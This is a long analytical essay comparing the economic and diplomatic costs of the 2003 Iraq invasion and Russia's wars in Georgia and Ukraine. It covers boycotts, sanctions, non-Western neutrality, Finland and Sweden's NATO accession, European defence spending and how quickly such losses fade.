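The political scientists Christina Davis and Sophie Meunier, however, found in *Business as Usual?* that negative political events, including the quarrel with France, had not hurt American or Japanese trade and investment. *What is the Economic Impact of Transatlantic Tensions?* (Meunier 2009) attributes this mainly to the dominance of multinational companies, which carry out most of the trade. An American company will not stop buying from its own French subsidiary because of a speech at the Security Council. A Brookings essay from the same decade also found that transatlantic business had flourished during the political crisis, except among companies that rely on government decisions, such as those selling to foreign defence ministries.

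These findings conflict less than they seem to, because trade between France and the United States could grow and still end up 9 per cent below the level it would otherwise have reached. That estimate depends on Michaels and Zhi's comparison of France with other euro countries, which is open to question. Germany, one of those countries, also opposed the war, so if Americans avoided German goods too, the true loss to France was larger than the estimate. If French exports would have lagged behind those of other euro countries anyway, the loss was smaller.

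Wine should be the easiest product to study because buyers can readily recognize and replace a French bottle. The Washington Times (2003) reported that US imports of French wine in the first quarter of 2003 were worth $218 million, more than 40 per cent above the previous year's figure. Importers had placed most of the orders before the quarrel, and the euro had gained about a fifth against the dollar in a year, which raised the dollar value of the same wine in the customs figures. The increase therefore does not show that the boycott failed.

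Sales in shops are better evidence, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie found that the boycott reduced weekly sales of French wine by 26 per cent at its worst and by 13 per cent over six months. *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, by Orley Ashenfelter and his colleagues, found no effect after accounting for French wine's years-long decline in the United States and the usual fall in wine sales after the winter holidays. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-French Commercial Ties* also found little impact on wine, perfume, handbags and cheese, the products most exposed to a boycott.

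The American boycott over France's opposition to the war fell partly on American companies. Kelly (2015), in *Study tracks U.S. boycott of French-sounding products during 2003 Iraq war*, describes research by two University of Virginia professors who found that American shoppers did change what they bought, but that many mistook American brands with French-sounding names, such as Grey Poupon mustard, for French ones.

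Michaels and Zhi estimate that American exports to France fell by about 8 or 9 per cent. Sofronis Clerides, Peter Davis and Antonis Michis studied sales of American consumer goods in Arab countries after the invasion and found clearer losses for soft drinks than for detergents. This is consistent with buyers making a political point, since a well-known American cola is a more obvious symbol of the United States than washing powder.

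### The two cases as a share of output

The table converts these findings into shares of one year's output. The 2003 estimates use figures from the time. The United States sold France about $19 billion of goods in 2002 and bought about $28 billion. Annual output was about $11 trillion in the United States and about $1.8 trillion in France.

| Who lost | What was lost | Share of one year's output |
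|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2014–18 | Output, by the end of the period | 1 to 2.5% |
| Russia, since 2022 | Output, before the effect of war spending | Perhaps 1 to 2% a year |
| France, 2003–05 | $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year of exports to the United States | 0.1 to 0.3% |
| United States, after 2003 | About $1.7 billion a year of exports to France | 0.015% |

Even the mild sanctions after Crimea cost Russia at least sixty times as large a share of its output as the United States lost in sales to France. The real gap is wider because lost exports overstate lost output, since exporters can usually sell some of the goods elsewhere. The American figure leaves out sales lost in other countries, but those would have to be many times larger than the lost sales to France to close the gap. France had criticized the Iraq war, which the United States started, yet it lost between nine and eighteen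 times as large a share of its output as the United States did.

Russia lost more than the United States mostly because it faced official sanctions rather than private boycotts. Companies had to obey the bans on lending and trade that caused Russia's losses, whereas individuals in 2003 could choose what to buy, and many kept drinking French wine. The lack of a Security Council mandate probably deprived the United States of about $9 billion in allied contributions in 2003, roughly 0.08 per cent of American output. That is five times its lost exports to France but far less than Russia lost after Crimea.

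## Trade figures and official statements: why most non-Western states stayed neutral on Ukraine

Russia's losses after 2022 would have been much larger if every government that condemned the invasion had also stopped trading with it, but hardly any outside the West did. Calling these governments neutral, as commentators usually do, blurs the differences between voting to condemn an attacker, imposing sanctions on it and cutting trade with it. Many governments voted to condemn the invasion but neither imposed sanctions nor cut trade, and several now trade with Russia far more than they did before the war.

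### How many states did each

In March 2022, 141 of the UN's 193 members voted to condemn the invasion. Stoner (2024), in *Is Russia Losing in Ukraine but Winning in the Global South?*, counts 45 countries that adopted sanctions. Of these, only Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are outside the group of rich countries she calls the global north. Since Taiwan has no UN seat, at least 97 of the 141 governments that condemned the invasion imposed no sanctions. None in the global south, a loose label for most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, had openly offered Ukraine weapons.

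The gap is partly legal. *What Are Countries Doing to Counter Russia's War?*, by the compliance firm Castellum.AI, reports that most countries have no sanctions programme of their own and apply whatever the United Nations or the European Union adopts. Russia's veto rules out UN sanctions. But Stoner points out that Turkey, India, Israel and China could all have acted without passing new laws.

No clean count of the states that cut trade with Russia is possible, because even the sanctioning states kept buying whatever they had not banned. Raghunandan and Katinas (2025), in *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, report that Spain's purchases of Russian liquefied gas almost doubled that month. Tankers owned or insured in the G7 countries and their partners still carried 27 per cent of Russia's crude exports.

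A peace summit in Bürgenstock, Switzerland, in June 2024 was a milder test. The summit's final text reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity but dealt mostly with food, nuclear safety and the return of prisoners and deported children. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and several Gulf states attended but did not sign. Wessel and Deen count 89 eventual signatories, which account for about 64 per cent of world output and 22 per cent of world population. Some of the states that refused objected to Russia's absence, and others to Israel's presence.

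The governments in the table voted very differently, but none of them joined the sanctions.

| | Votes | Stated reason | Trade with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Abstained | Its people need affordable oil, and the war needs dialogue | Crude imports up from about 0.1 million barrels a day in 2021 to about 1.7 million in November 2026 |
| China | Mostly abstained, but opposed the Human Rights Council suspension | Every state has security concerns, and only the Security Council may order sanctions | $147 billion in 2021, $228 billion in 2025 |
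| Turkey | Voted to condemn | It applies only UN sanctions and wants to mediate | Imports of $29 billion in 2021, $59 billion in 2022, about $44 billion in 2024 |
| South Africa | Abstained | Non-alignment, and a wish to mediate | Under half a per cent of its trade before the invasion |
| Brazil | Voted to condemn, but abstained on the suspension | Peace talks must include both sides | Almost no Russian diesel in 2021, about half of its diesel imports in 2023 |
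| Gulf states | Voted to condemn, but abstained on the suspension | They offer neutral ground for talks and prisoner exchanges | Emirati trade up 68 per cent in 2022, to $9 billion |

### Oil, payments and re-exports

Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's crude in 2021, because refiners could buy from the nearby Gulf for less. When Europe stopped buying Russian oil, sellers had to offer discounts to attract customers farther away. India took between 1.4 million and just over 2 million barrels a day from 2023 to 2025, according to UA.News' *India has cut back on Russian oil purchases*. At the average discount of $14 a barrel in those years, 1.7 million barrels a day would have saved India almost $9 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of its output. The true saving was smaller, because the longer journey added to shipping costs.

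Indian refiners have followed the price fairly closely ever since. Outlook India's *India Maintains €2.5 Billion Russian Oil Purchases In October* reported that Reliance Industries and two other refiners paused their imports after Washington sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025. By February 2026 India was buying only about 1.05 million barrels a day from Russia. After the war on Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, purchases doubled within a month, and they reached a record 2.8 million in July. Outlook India's *Iran War Oil Crisis Explained* (2026) lists an American sanctions waiver among the reasons. When Gulf oil returned in the autumn, Russian crude cost more than the Dubai benchmark, while Iraqi and Saudi crude cost less. Purchases fell by about 40 per cent from the July peak, although Russia remained India's largest supplier, with 35 per cent of its imports in November, according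 to TASS's *Oil supplies from Russia to India reach 1.75 mln barrels per day*.

Payment was harder to arrange than shipping, because sanctions had cut Russia's large banks off from dollars and euros. India offered to pay in rupees, but it sells little that Russia wants, and in May 2023 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, complained that billions of rupees were sitting unused in Indian banks. Traders moved towards Emirati dirhams and Chinese yuan. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that the share of Russian imports invoiced in yuan rose from 3 per cent to 20 per cent during 2022. From December 2023 Washington threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Many banks in China, Turkey and the Emirates then began to delay or refuse Russian business, even though their governments stayed neutral,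 because they needed access to the dollar.

Banned Western goods often reached Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so lorries can drive on to Moscow without a normal customs check. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan grew roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2023, far more than its small economy could absorb. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov compared exports product by product and found that the increase in shipments to the three countries was concentrated in sanctioned goods. This increase replaced only a small part of the direct trade Russia had lost. Most of the replacement came from larger economies, above all China and Turkey.

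### Which explanations survive a test

Dependence on Russian weapons is the explanation for neutrality with the best statistical support. The voting studies by Farzanegan and Gholipour and by Good Authority both link votes to military ties. DIIS's *How African states voted on Russia's war in Ukraine*, a Danish study, similarly argues that some African rulers believe Moscow protects their hold on power, while Russia's economic presence on the continent is small.

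Zeng (2026), in *The Soviet Legacy and the Global South's Reactions to Russian Invasion*, argues that these ties long predate Putin. He examined how 105 developing countries voted on six General Assembly resolutions from the first year of the war. Countries that had received more Soviet economic aid, or a larger share of their weapons from the Soviet Union, were less likely to vote against Russia. This held when he compared the 30 largest aid recipients with otherwise similar countries. Rwanda, which had no close relationship with the Soviet Union, condemned the invasion even though it buys Russian grain and arms. South Africa abstained every time. It hardly trades with Russia, but Moscow armed and trained its ruling party during the struggle against apartheid.

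Zeng's surveys suggest how such a link might last. In African countries that had received a lot of Soviet aid, his model predicts that 30 per cent of graduates over 50 saw Russia's influence as very positive before the invasion, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Only 512 respondents were in this group. Like other studies of these votes, his counts an abstention as support for Russia.

Grain imports explain less of this neutrality. Russia and Ukraine together supplied about 85 per cent of Egypt's wheat imports before the war, according to PILPG's *The Global South and the Russian War on Ukraine*, yet Egypt voted to condemn the invasion. A country that depends on both sides for wheat has a reason to want the war to end, but no obvious reason to favour either. Brazil relied heavily on Russian fertilizer and also voted to condemn the invasion.

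Commercial gain cannot explain India's abstention in March 2022, because its refiners had not yet begun buying Russian oil in quantity. Bruegel found that existing trade with Russia influenced votes in the global south, as did membership of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad. But governments had little reason to fear that a vote would hurt that trade, because Russia needed customers too badly to punish them. Argentina voted against Russia on all six resolutions in Zeng's study, and its trade with Russia did not suffer. India, however, would have lost its discount on Russian oil, and Turkey about a third of its gas, if they had imposed sanctions. Trade therefore explains the refusal to impose sanctions much better than it explains the votes.

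In public, officials most often accuse the West of double standards. They say the Security Council did not authorize the invasion of Iraq either, yet nobody sanctioned the United States. Experts whom Wessel and Deen consulted repeatedly made the same complaint and asked why a European war should concern the whole world when African and Asian wars do not. Stoner also cites Western support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen and Israel's in Gaza.

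The explanation that resentment over Iraq kept states neutral rests mostly on speeches and interviews, and it is hard to test because nearly every government in the global south could voice that resentment. It does not explain why Kenya and Zambia voted against Russia while South Africa abstained. In a speech just before the invasion, Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, compared Russia's conduct to the colonial division of Africa and also condemned other powerful states for breaking international law. So resentment over Iraq can lead a government to condemn both wars.

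Resentment of past Western conduct seems to matter more when a resolution carries a penalty. About 70 per cent of the countries in Zeng's sample withheld support from the resolutions on Russia's suspension and on reparations, compared with an average of 36 per cent for the other four resolutions. Some opponents of reparations pointed out that Western states had never paid for colonialism. Serbia is a more direct case. It often votes with the European Union on Ukraine but refuses to impose sanctions, and it still resents NATO's 1999 bombing, which the Security Council had not authorized. If Iraq had a similar effect elsewhere, the 2003 invasion was still losing the United States support nineteen years later, when it needed partners against Russia, though nobody has measured how much.

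Non-alignment, the policy of staying out of the great powers' quarrels, can partly be seen in voting records. Wessel and Deen calculate that South Africa has abstained or been absent in at least half of all its Assembly votes since it joined, so its behaviour over Ukraine was not unusual. In India the doctrine is harder to separate from interest, because neutrality also brought cheaper oil. Indian refiners began cutting their Russian purchases while New Delhi was negotiating with Washington over tariffs, according to UNN's *Russian oil is losing ground in one of its biggest markets*. The government could describe these cuts, like its neutrality, as strategic autonomy.

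Opinion polls give some support to the idea that people in these countries see the war differently. In a survey of 22 countries in the summer of 2022, which Stoner cites, 56 per cent of Indians, 54 per cent of Nigerians and 49 per cent of South Africans agreed that Russia was justified in wanting more influence over Ukraine than the West has, while 78 per cent of people in Britain disagreed. The question was about influence, so people could agree and still oppose the invasion. Nigeria's government voted to condemn Russia, although most Nigerians polled sympathized with Russia's aim. In another poll, early in 2023, 51 per cent of Indians called Russia an ally that shared their interests and values.

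### What neutral buyers were worth to Russia

In October 2025 Russia earned €524 million a day from fossil fuels. China bought €5.8 billion worth that month, India €3.1 billion and Turkey €2.7 billion, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia's Fossil Fuel Exports Hit a New Low*, which cites the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). Together they accounted for about 70 per cent of the total. At that rate, their purchases would come to about €139 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of Russia's economic output.

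That figure is an upper limit on what their neutrality saved Russia, and the true amount was probably much lower. If all three had refused, world oil prices would have jumped and Russia would have sold some of the oil elsewhere. Western governments did not want them to refuse. They designed the price cap to keep Russian oil on the market while reducing what Russia earned from it, and that depended on buyers in Asia. The level at which they set the cap also mattered a great deal. Katinas and Raghunandan estimate that a cap of $30 a barrel would have cut Russia's oil export revenue by 40 per cent between December 2022 and October 2025.

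The American and Israeli war on Iran then helped Russia more than any neutral government had. CREA's *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) estimates that the Hormuz crisis added €31 billion to Russia's seaborne oil and gas revenue in six months. That is more than the oil discount had been costing Russia in a year. India spent a record €6.4 billion on Russian fossil fuels in October 2026, according to Daily Pioneer's *India's Russian oil imports hit record 6.4B Euro* (2026), about twice as much as a year earlier.

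### Weaker bargaining power

China's trade with Russia rose by 32.1 per cent to $242.5 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to Chinese customs data in ПРАЙМ's *Товарооборот России и Китая за январь-октябрь вырос на 32,1%* (2026). China's total trade also grew quickly, by 25.3 per cent, according to Sputnik's *China's Foreign Trade Up 25.3% Y/Y to $6.523 Trillion in January-October* (2026). Chinese imports grew by 31.5 per cent from Russia and by 29 per cent from the whole world, so China hardly shifted towards Russian suppliers. However, its exports to Russia grew by 33 per cent, much faster than the 22.7 per cent growth in its total exports.

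Russia accounts for less than 4 per cent of China's trade, while China accounts for about a third of Russia's. If the two fell out, China would have to replace a supplier, but Russia would have to replace its main market and its main source of machinery and electronics. Beijing has used this advantage patiently. Russia has wanted a second large gas pipeline to China for years to replace its lost European sales. When Gazprom announced a memorandum on it in September 2025, the two sides had still not agreed on a price. The imbalance also shows in the extra that Chinese exporters charge Russia for sanctioned goods.

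India has less power over Russia than China does, but its refiners can switch suppliers within weeks, as they did in the autumn of 2026. By 2023, Good Authority reported, Russia's arms exports had fallen by about a third since 2020, and India had cancelled several contracts and was building up its own defence industry. Russia needed the weapons in Ukraine and could not deliver some of what India had ordered, so most of the lost sales came from the war rather than from Indian disapproval.

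## Defence records: Finland, Sweden and European rearmament after 2022

Unlike China, India and Turkey, Russia's neighbours in northern Europe could not treat the war in Ukraine as other countries' business. Finland and Sweden had stayed out of military alliances throughout the Cold War, but both applied to join NATO within three months of the invasion. NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Other European governments then raised their defence budgets faster than they had in decades. Russia had demanded in December 2021 that NATO stop admitting new members, so the invasion left it worse off by its own standard.

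### Opinion in Finland and Sweden

In autumn 2021, 26 per cent of Finns wanted to join NATO and 40 per cent did not, according to EVA's *There has been a sharp increase in support for NATO membership* (2021). EVA, a Finnish business think tank, has asked the question since 1998, and the title suggests that even 26 per cent was high by earlier standards. Prime Minister Sanna Marin said in January 2022 that an application during her term was "very unlikely".

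Days after the invasion, a poll for the public broadcaster Yle found 53 per cent of Finns in favour of joining NATO and 28 per cent against (The Japan Times, 2022). EVA's interviews between 4 and 15 March found 60 per cent in favour and 19 per cent against. *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (Haavisto, 2022) also reports that 48 per cent would have supported joining even if the country's leaders did not. Finnish voters changed their minds before their government announced a position, so the government did not have to persuade them. By November, 78 per cent viewed membership positively, RFE/RL reported.

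The Finnish parliament endorsed the application on 17 May by 188 votes to 8. The Parliament of Finland's *Parliament supports Finland's NATO application* (2022) records more than 14 hours of debate and 212 speeches the day before, although the government did not strictly need the vote.

Swedish opinion moved less. In Demoskop polls, support for joining NATO rose from 42 per cent in January 2022 to 51 per cent in early March. The governing Social Democrats had long opposed membership, and on 8 March the prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, said that applying would further destabilize the region. Her party reversed its position on 15 May, when Finland was about to apply, which would have left Sweden as the only Nordic country outside the alliance. AP's *Sweden signs NATO request, Finland formally endorses move* (2022) reported that Sweden signed its application two days later. The two countries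 submitted their applications together on 18 May.

### Delays by Turkey and Hungary

NATO admits a country only if every member agrees. Turkey objected that Sweden, and to a lesser extent Finland, sheltered members of the PKK and had restricted arms sales to Turkey since its 2019 offensive in Syria. Both applicants promised concessions at a NATO summit in Madrid in June 2022, and 28 of the 30 members, all but Turkey and Hungary, had ratified their accession by the end of September.

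In January 2023 a far-right activist burned a Koran near the Turkish embassy in Stockholm, and Turkey suspended the talks. Finland then went ahead without Sweden. The Hungarian and Turkish parliaments approved its membership in the last week of March, and it joined on 4 April 2023.

Turkey approved Sweden's accession in January 2024, and within days the United States approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighters that Turkey had wanted for years. Hungary's government, which resented Swedish criticism of its democracy, dropped its resistance in late February, just after agreeing to buy four more Swedish Gripen fighters. Sweden joined NATO on 7 March 2024, almost 22 months after applying.

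Turkey had voted to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, and its objections to Finland and Sweden joining NATO were unrelated to whether the invasion was lawful. As it had when the United States asked for bases in 2003, Turkey was bargaining over something others could not get without its agreement. Russia gained from the delay without having to offer anything.

### What membership changed militarily

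Finland's accession added 1,340 kilometres to NATO's land border with Russia, more than doubling it. Russia is now the only Baltic Sea state outside the alliance. NATO's plans to defend Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had relied heavily on a narrow strip of land between Poland and Lithuania. NATO can now also use Swedish ports and airfields, and the island of Gotland in the middle of the Baltic.

Finland has 5.6 million people, but it kept conscription after the Cold War and can mobilize about 280,000 soldiers from some 870,000 reservists. It ordered 64 F-35 fighters in December 2021, two months before the invasion. NATO therefore gained an army that mostly existed already. Membership added a commitment to fight together and the planning that depends on it. NATO's annual report for 2025 describes both a new land headquarters at Mikkeli in south-eastern Finland and plans to station a multinational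 force in the country.

Russia threatened a military response to Finland joining NATO, and Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, suggested that it might deploy nuclear weapons in the Baltic region. In 2024 Russia re-established a separate Leningrad Military District facing Finland and formed a new army corps in Karelia, across the border. But it also sent most of its land forces in the area to Ukraine. Yle reported in June 2024 that about 80 per cent of the troops and equipment near Finland had left. Russia would hardly have moved them if its commanders had expected NATO to attack from Finland. Finnish membership has probably placed little burden on Russia so far. Russia will have to spend more if it garrisons the border properly after the war, and satellite images have shown it building barracks and storage there.

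### European defence budgets

In 2014 Canada and the European members of NATO spent $279 billion on defence, in 2021 prices. They spent $359 billion in 2021 and an estimated $574 billion in 2025. They expect to spend about $634 billion in 2026, according to *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian think tank ICDS. That is 42.7 per cent of the alliance's total, up from 30.3 per cent in 2021.

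The table gives spending as a percentage of GDP. The figures up to 2025 come from the NATO report, and those for 2026 come from ICDS and Știrile ProTV's *Lista extinsă a țărilor care ating obiectivele NATO pentru cheltuielile de apărare* (2026), a Romanian summary of the same estimates. A dash means neither has an exact figure.

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European members and Canada | 1.40 | 1.62 | 2.33 | 2.53 |
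| Lithuania | 0.88 | 1.95 | 4.00 | 5.33 |
| Poland | 1.86 | 2.19 | 4.30 | 4.68 |
| Finland | 1.46 | 1.41 | 2.87 | – |
| Sweden | 1.07 | 1.44 | 2.50 | over 3 |
| Germany | 1.16 | 1.43 | 2.39 | 2.69 |
| Britain | 2.13 | 2.25 | 2.31 | 2.56 |
| France | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.05 | 2.22 |
| Spain | 0.92 | 1.02 | 2.00 | – |
| United States | 3.71 | 3.47 | 3.19 | 3.17 |

NATO's spending targets rose too. At a summit in Wales in 2014, members agreed to aim for 2 per cent of GDP, a decision NATO (2026) attributes to the annexation of Crimea and instability in the Middle East. In 2023 they made that a minimum. At The Hague in June 2025 they promised to spend 5 per cent by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for related spending such as protecting infrastructure. Spain obtained an exemption.

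To borrow more for defence, Germany had to change its constitution, which limits government borrowing through a rule known as the debt brake. In June 2022, three months after the invasion, parliament amended it to create a €100 billion fund for the armed forces outside the limit. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution again, so that most defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP no longer counts towards the limit. This was less than a month after the United States had voted against Ukraine's resolution at the General Assembly, and after Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had said that Europe must gradually become independent of the United States.

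### How much of the increase the invasion explains

ICDS and Reuters' *All NATO members hit old spending target, only three meet new goal* (2025) both attribute European rearmament to the threat from Russia and to American demands. The figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

Between 2014 and 2021, defence spending by NATO's European members and Canada grew by about 3.7 per cent a year after inflation. At that rate, spending would have reached about $414 billion in 2025. Actual spending, without Finland and Sweden, which were not members in 2021, was about $549 billion, or $135 billion more. The same calculation puts 2024 spending $60 billion above the trend. Donald Trump did not return to office until January 2025, so the invasion probably explains nearly all of that $60 billion.

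The further $75 billion is harder to attribute. Belgium, Canada, Italy, Portugal and Spain, which had all been well below 2 per cent, accounted for $41 billion of the total increase in 2025. NATO's estimates put Italy at 2.01 per cent and the other four, along with Albania, at exactly 2.00. Fear of Russia would not have led them all to the same figure. They were meeting a target under American pressure, and some did so partly by counting spending they had previously left out. The estimates were somewhat optimistic, since revised figures later put Albania, Czechia and Slovenia below 2 per cent.

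The countries near Russia behaved differently. Poland's defence spending rose by 48 per cent in 2023, when Joe Biden was president and the old target still applied. Janes, a defence publisher, attributes the very high Estonian and Latvian budgets to the two countries' closeness to Russia and their view of the threat.

American pressure had also achieved much less before the invasion. Trump made similar demands in his first term, when spending grew by an average of 4.6 per cent a year. At that pace it would have reached about $430 billion in 2025, so his demands alone might have left it $120 billion below the actual figure. His second-term demands were more alarming because he questioned whether the United States would defend its allies at all, but they were alarming largely because Russia was at war in Europe. The invasion therefore probably explains at least $60 billion of the $135 billion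 excess in 2025, and perhaps as much as $120 billion.

Russia does not pay for this rearmament. It loses to the extent that it must match the new forces or can no longer intimidate its neighbours, and there is no monetary figure for either loss.

European rearmament does not penalize the United States either, since the United States had asked for it. Still, the Iran war has given Europeans more reason to doubt American protection. Reuters' *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada’s defence spending* reported that in March 2026 Trump complained that NATO countries had done "absolutely nothing" to help. Some of them had refused him bases. In June the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). Most governments had set their 2026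 budgets before the war, so any effect on their spending should show later.

### Why Crimea was not enough

The annexation of Crimea was also unlawful, but it did not bring Finland or Sweden into NATO. In one March 2014 survey, only 22 per cent of Finns wanted to join. Finland and Sweden signed agreements that September to make it easier to receive NATO forces, and began training more closely with each other. Sweden brought back conscription in 2017 and returned troops to Gotland. Finland, however, spent a slightly smaller share of its output on defence in 2021 than in 2014.

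Finns could still see the seizure of Crimea as a special case, because Crimea had a Russian naval base and a mostly Russian-speaking population, but they could not see the attempt to capture Kyiv that way.

Finland had held back from applying to join NATO because it saw the right to apply as a warning to Moscow that would be wasted if used too early. Russia's demand in December 2021 for an end to NATO enlargement threatened to take that right away. The invasion of Ukraine also showed the limits of partnership with NATO. Like Finland and Sweden, Ukraine cooperated with NATO but had no promise of defence, and when Russia invaded, NATO members sent weapons but did not fight.

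### Fear and the breach of law

Finnish politicians mostly justified the NATO application on security grounds. Jussi Halla-aho, who presented the foreign affairs committee's report to parliament, said that Finland makes such decisions to strengthen its security. DW's *Finland approves NATO membership application* (2022) quotes the committee's warning about Russia's "goal of dividing Europe into new spheres of influence". EVA traced the change in opinion to a greater threat from Russia.

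Comparison with other neutral countries also points to fear as a motive for joining NATO. Austria and Ireland, like Finland and Sweden, belonged to the European Union but not to NATO when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both condemned the invasion and joined the sanctions, but neither applied for NATO membership, and Austrian support for joining stayed low. All four governments were responding to the same breach of the UN Charter, but Finland had a long border with Russia, while Austria and Ireland had none.

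An advocate of the illegality account can reply that Finns were afraid because of the breach. Russia did not become stronger between January and March 2022, and much of its army was busy elsewhere, but Finns changed their view of its intentions. In 1994 Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and its 1992 treaty with Finland contained a similar promise about Finland's. Breaking one such promise gives the holders of others reason to worry. If Russian troops had entered Ukraine lawfully, say at its government's request against an invader, few Finns would have felt threatened.

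The reply seems right but incomplete. It treats a breach of the law as evidence that the attacker is dangerous, as balance-of-threat theory would predict, and not as a reason to punish. It also cannot explain the weak response to earlier breaches. After Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, the Finnish prime minister, Matti Vanhanen, concluded that Finland needed closer ties with Russia. An unlawful war seems to produce new alliances against the attacker when it is large and other states think they could be attacked next.

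### No alliance against the United States after 2003

After the invasion of Iraq, few states could imagine being attacked next. The governments that Washington had named as enemies had the most reason to fear it, and they reacted differently. North Korea, which had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, said in April 2003 that only a strong deterrent could prevent war, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, after years of seeking relief from sanctions. American intelligence later concluded that Iran had stopped work on designing a warhead in autumn 2003. North Korea, Libya and Iran did not form alliances with one another.

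France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg came closest among America's allies to organising their defence without it. In April 2003 their leaders proposed a European military headquarters separate from NATO's. Britain and others objected, and the European Union ended up with a small planning unit, partly inside NATO's own headquarters. European countries did not rearm, and by the end of the decade they were spending a smaller share of their output on defence than in 2003. Seven countries joined NATO in March 2004, a year after the United States invaded Iraq. They had been invited before the war, but none withdrew.

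Lieber and Alexander, who dismissed soft balancing, and Paul, who defended it, agreed that the other major powers did not fear the United States enough to form an alliance against it. The record fits that view, but the comparison with Russia is also too favourable to the United States. Finland could join an alliance far stronger than Russia, while a government frightened of the United States in 2003 had no such option because the United States led the strongest alliance in the world.

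## Cases followed over time: how long the costs lasted

Finland and Sweden are unlikely to leave NATO when the war in Ukraine ends, so that loss to Russia will probably last for decades. Other losses are brief. About three months after Russian troops entered Georgia in 2008, the European Union agreed to restart the partnership talks it had broken off in protest. A government considering an attack would want to know how long each loss will last as well as how large it will be.

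### Measuring how a loss fades

One simple measure is when an indicator has regained half of what it lost from its level before the dispute began. In a hypothetical case where 60 per cent of a country's people liked the attacker before the war and 20 per cent did afterwards, this would be when the figure returned to 40 per cent. The date of full recovery is less useful because other events push the indicator up or down over several years.

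The starting level has to come from before the dispute, which may begin well before the fighting. For Iraq that means the summer of 2002, since much of the damage to American standing in Europe came before the invasion. Recoveries can also be temporary. German opinion of the United States was more than halfway back to its starting level in May 2003, but it then fell below the halfway mark and stayed there until 2009. So it is safer to date a recovery from when the indicator rises past that mark and stays above it.

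Diplomatic talks are either going on or suspended, so they have no halfway point. The analyst can instead list all the suspended channels and record when half of them have reopened.

The measure misses some losses altogether. The United States could not regain the northern front it lost in 2003 once the war was over. When a neighbour joins a hostile alliance by treaty, the half-life of that loss is undefined. Leaving such cases out of an average would make the losses look shorter-lived than they are. An indicator may also recover because other governments have given up on changing the attacker's behaviour, even though their opinion of the attack has not changed.

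### France and Germany after the invasion of Iraq

The Security Council never authorized the invasion of Iraq, but it accepted the occupation nine weeks later. On 22 May 2003 it adopted Resolution 1483, which gave the United States and its partners wide interim powers to govern Iraq and lifted the sanctions imposed in 1990, according to UN News' *Security Council approves interim arrangements, UN role in Iraq, lifts sanctions*. France, Germany and Russia were among the 14 members that voted for it. Syria (2003), the fifteenth member, missed the vote and wrote that it would have voted in favour if it had received instructions in time.

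The resolution recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers without approving the invasion, since an occupying army has legal duties towards the inhabitants whether or not it arrived lawfully. The war's opponents also had reasons to vote for the resolution. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Security Council lifted the sanctions, and the text gave the United Nations a role in the country. In August the Security Council voted 14 to none, with Syria abstaining, to welcome the new Iraqi Governing Council, which the Americans had set up (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes UN Assistance Mission in Iraq*, 2003).

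Military help was slower and smaller. Iraq's interim prime minister, Ayad Allawi, asked NATO for training on 22 June 2004, and its leaders agreed at their Istanbul summit six days later. Washington had hoped for a prominent NATO presence in Iraq. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Archive for Tuesday, June 29, 2004* (2004), Chirac replied that "any trace of NATO on Iraqi soil" was inopportune, and Schröder ruled out sending German soldiers. The first mission grew to only 60 people, according to the Directorate of History and Heritage's *NATO Training Implementation Mission*, a Canadian military record. The mission that followed trained more than 5,000 Iraqi soldiers before it left at the end of 2011. NATO calls the whole effort "relatively small" and says every ally contributed either inside or outside Iraq. Germany, for example, trained Iraqi police and logistics troops in the United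 Arab Emirates.

Outside Iraq, relations recovered faster. In September 2003 Bush met Schröder in New York and declared their differences over. A year later France and the United States co-sponsored Resolution 1559, which called on foreign forces, in practice Syria's, to leave Lebanon. In November 2004 the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that includes France and Germany, agreed to cancel 80 per cent of the roughly $39 billion Iraq owed its members.

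All of this happened under the two leaders who had opposed the war. Angela Merkel replaced Schröder in November 2005, and Nicolas Sarkozy replaced Chirac in May 2007. Both were friendlier to Washington, and Sarkozy brought France back into NATO's military command in 2009 after 43 years outside it. But neither sent combat troops to Iraq, and Merkel criticized the American prison at Guantánamo Bay just before her first visit to Bush. At the NATO summit in Bucharest in April 2008, both resisted Bush's wish to put Georgia and Ukraine on a formal path to membership.

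How long the costs lasted therefore depends on the indicator. They lasted nine weeks for cooperation in the Security Council and about a year and a half for joint diplomacy elsewhere, while French and German soldiers never joined the occupation.

### Russia after the war in Georgia

On the night of 7 August 2008 Georgia's army tried to retake South Ossetia, a breakaway region that Russia protected. Russian forces drove it out within days, advanced well beyond the region, and also entered western Georgia through Abkhazia, another breakaway region. President Sarkozy of France, which held the EU's rotating presidency, negotiated a ceasefire on 12 August. Two weeks later Russia recognized both regions as independent states.

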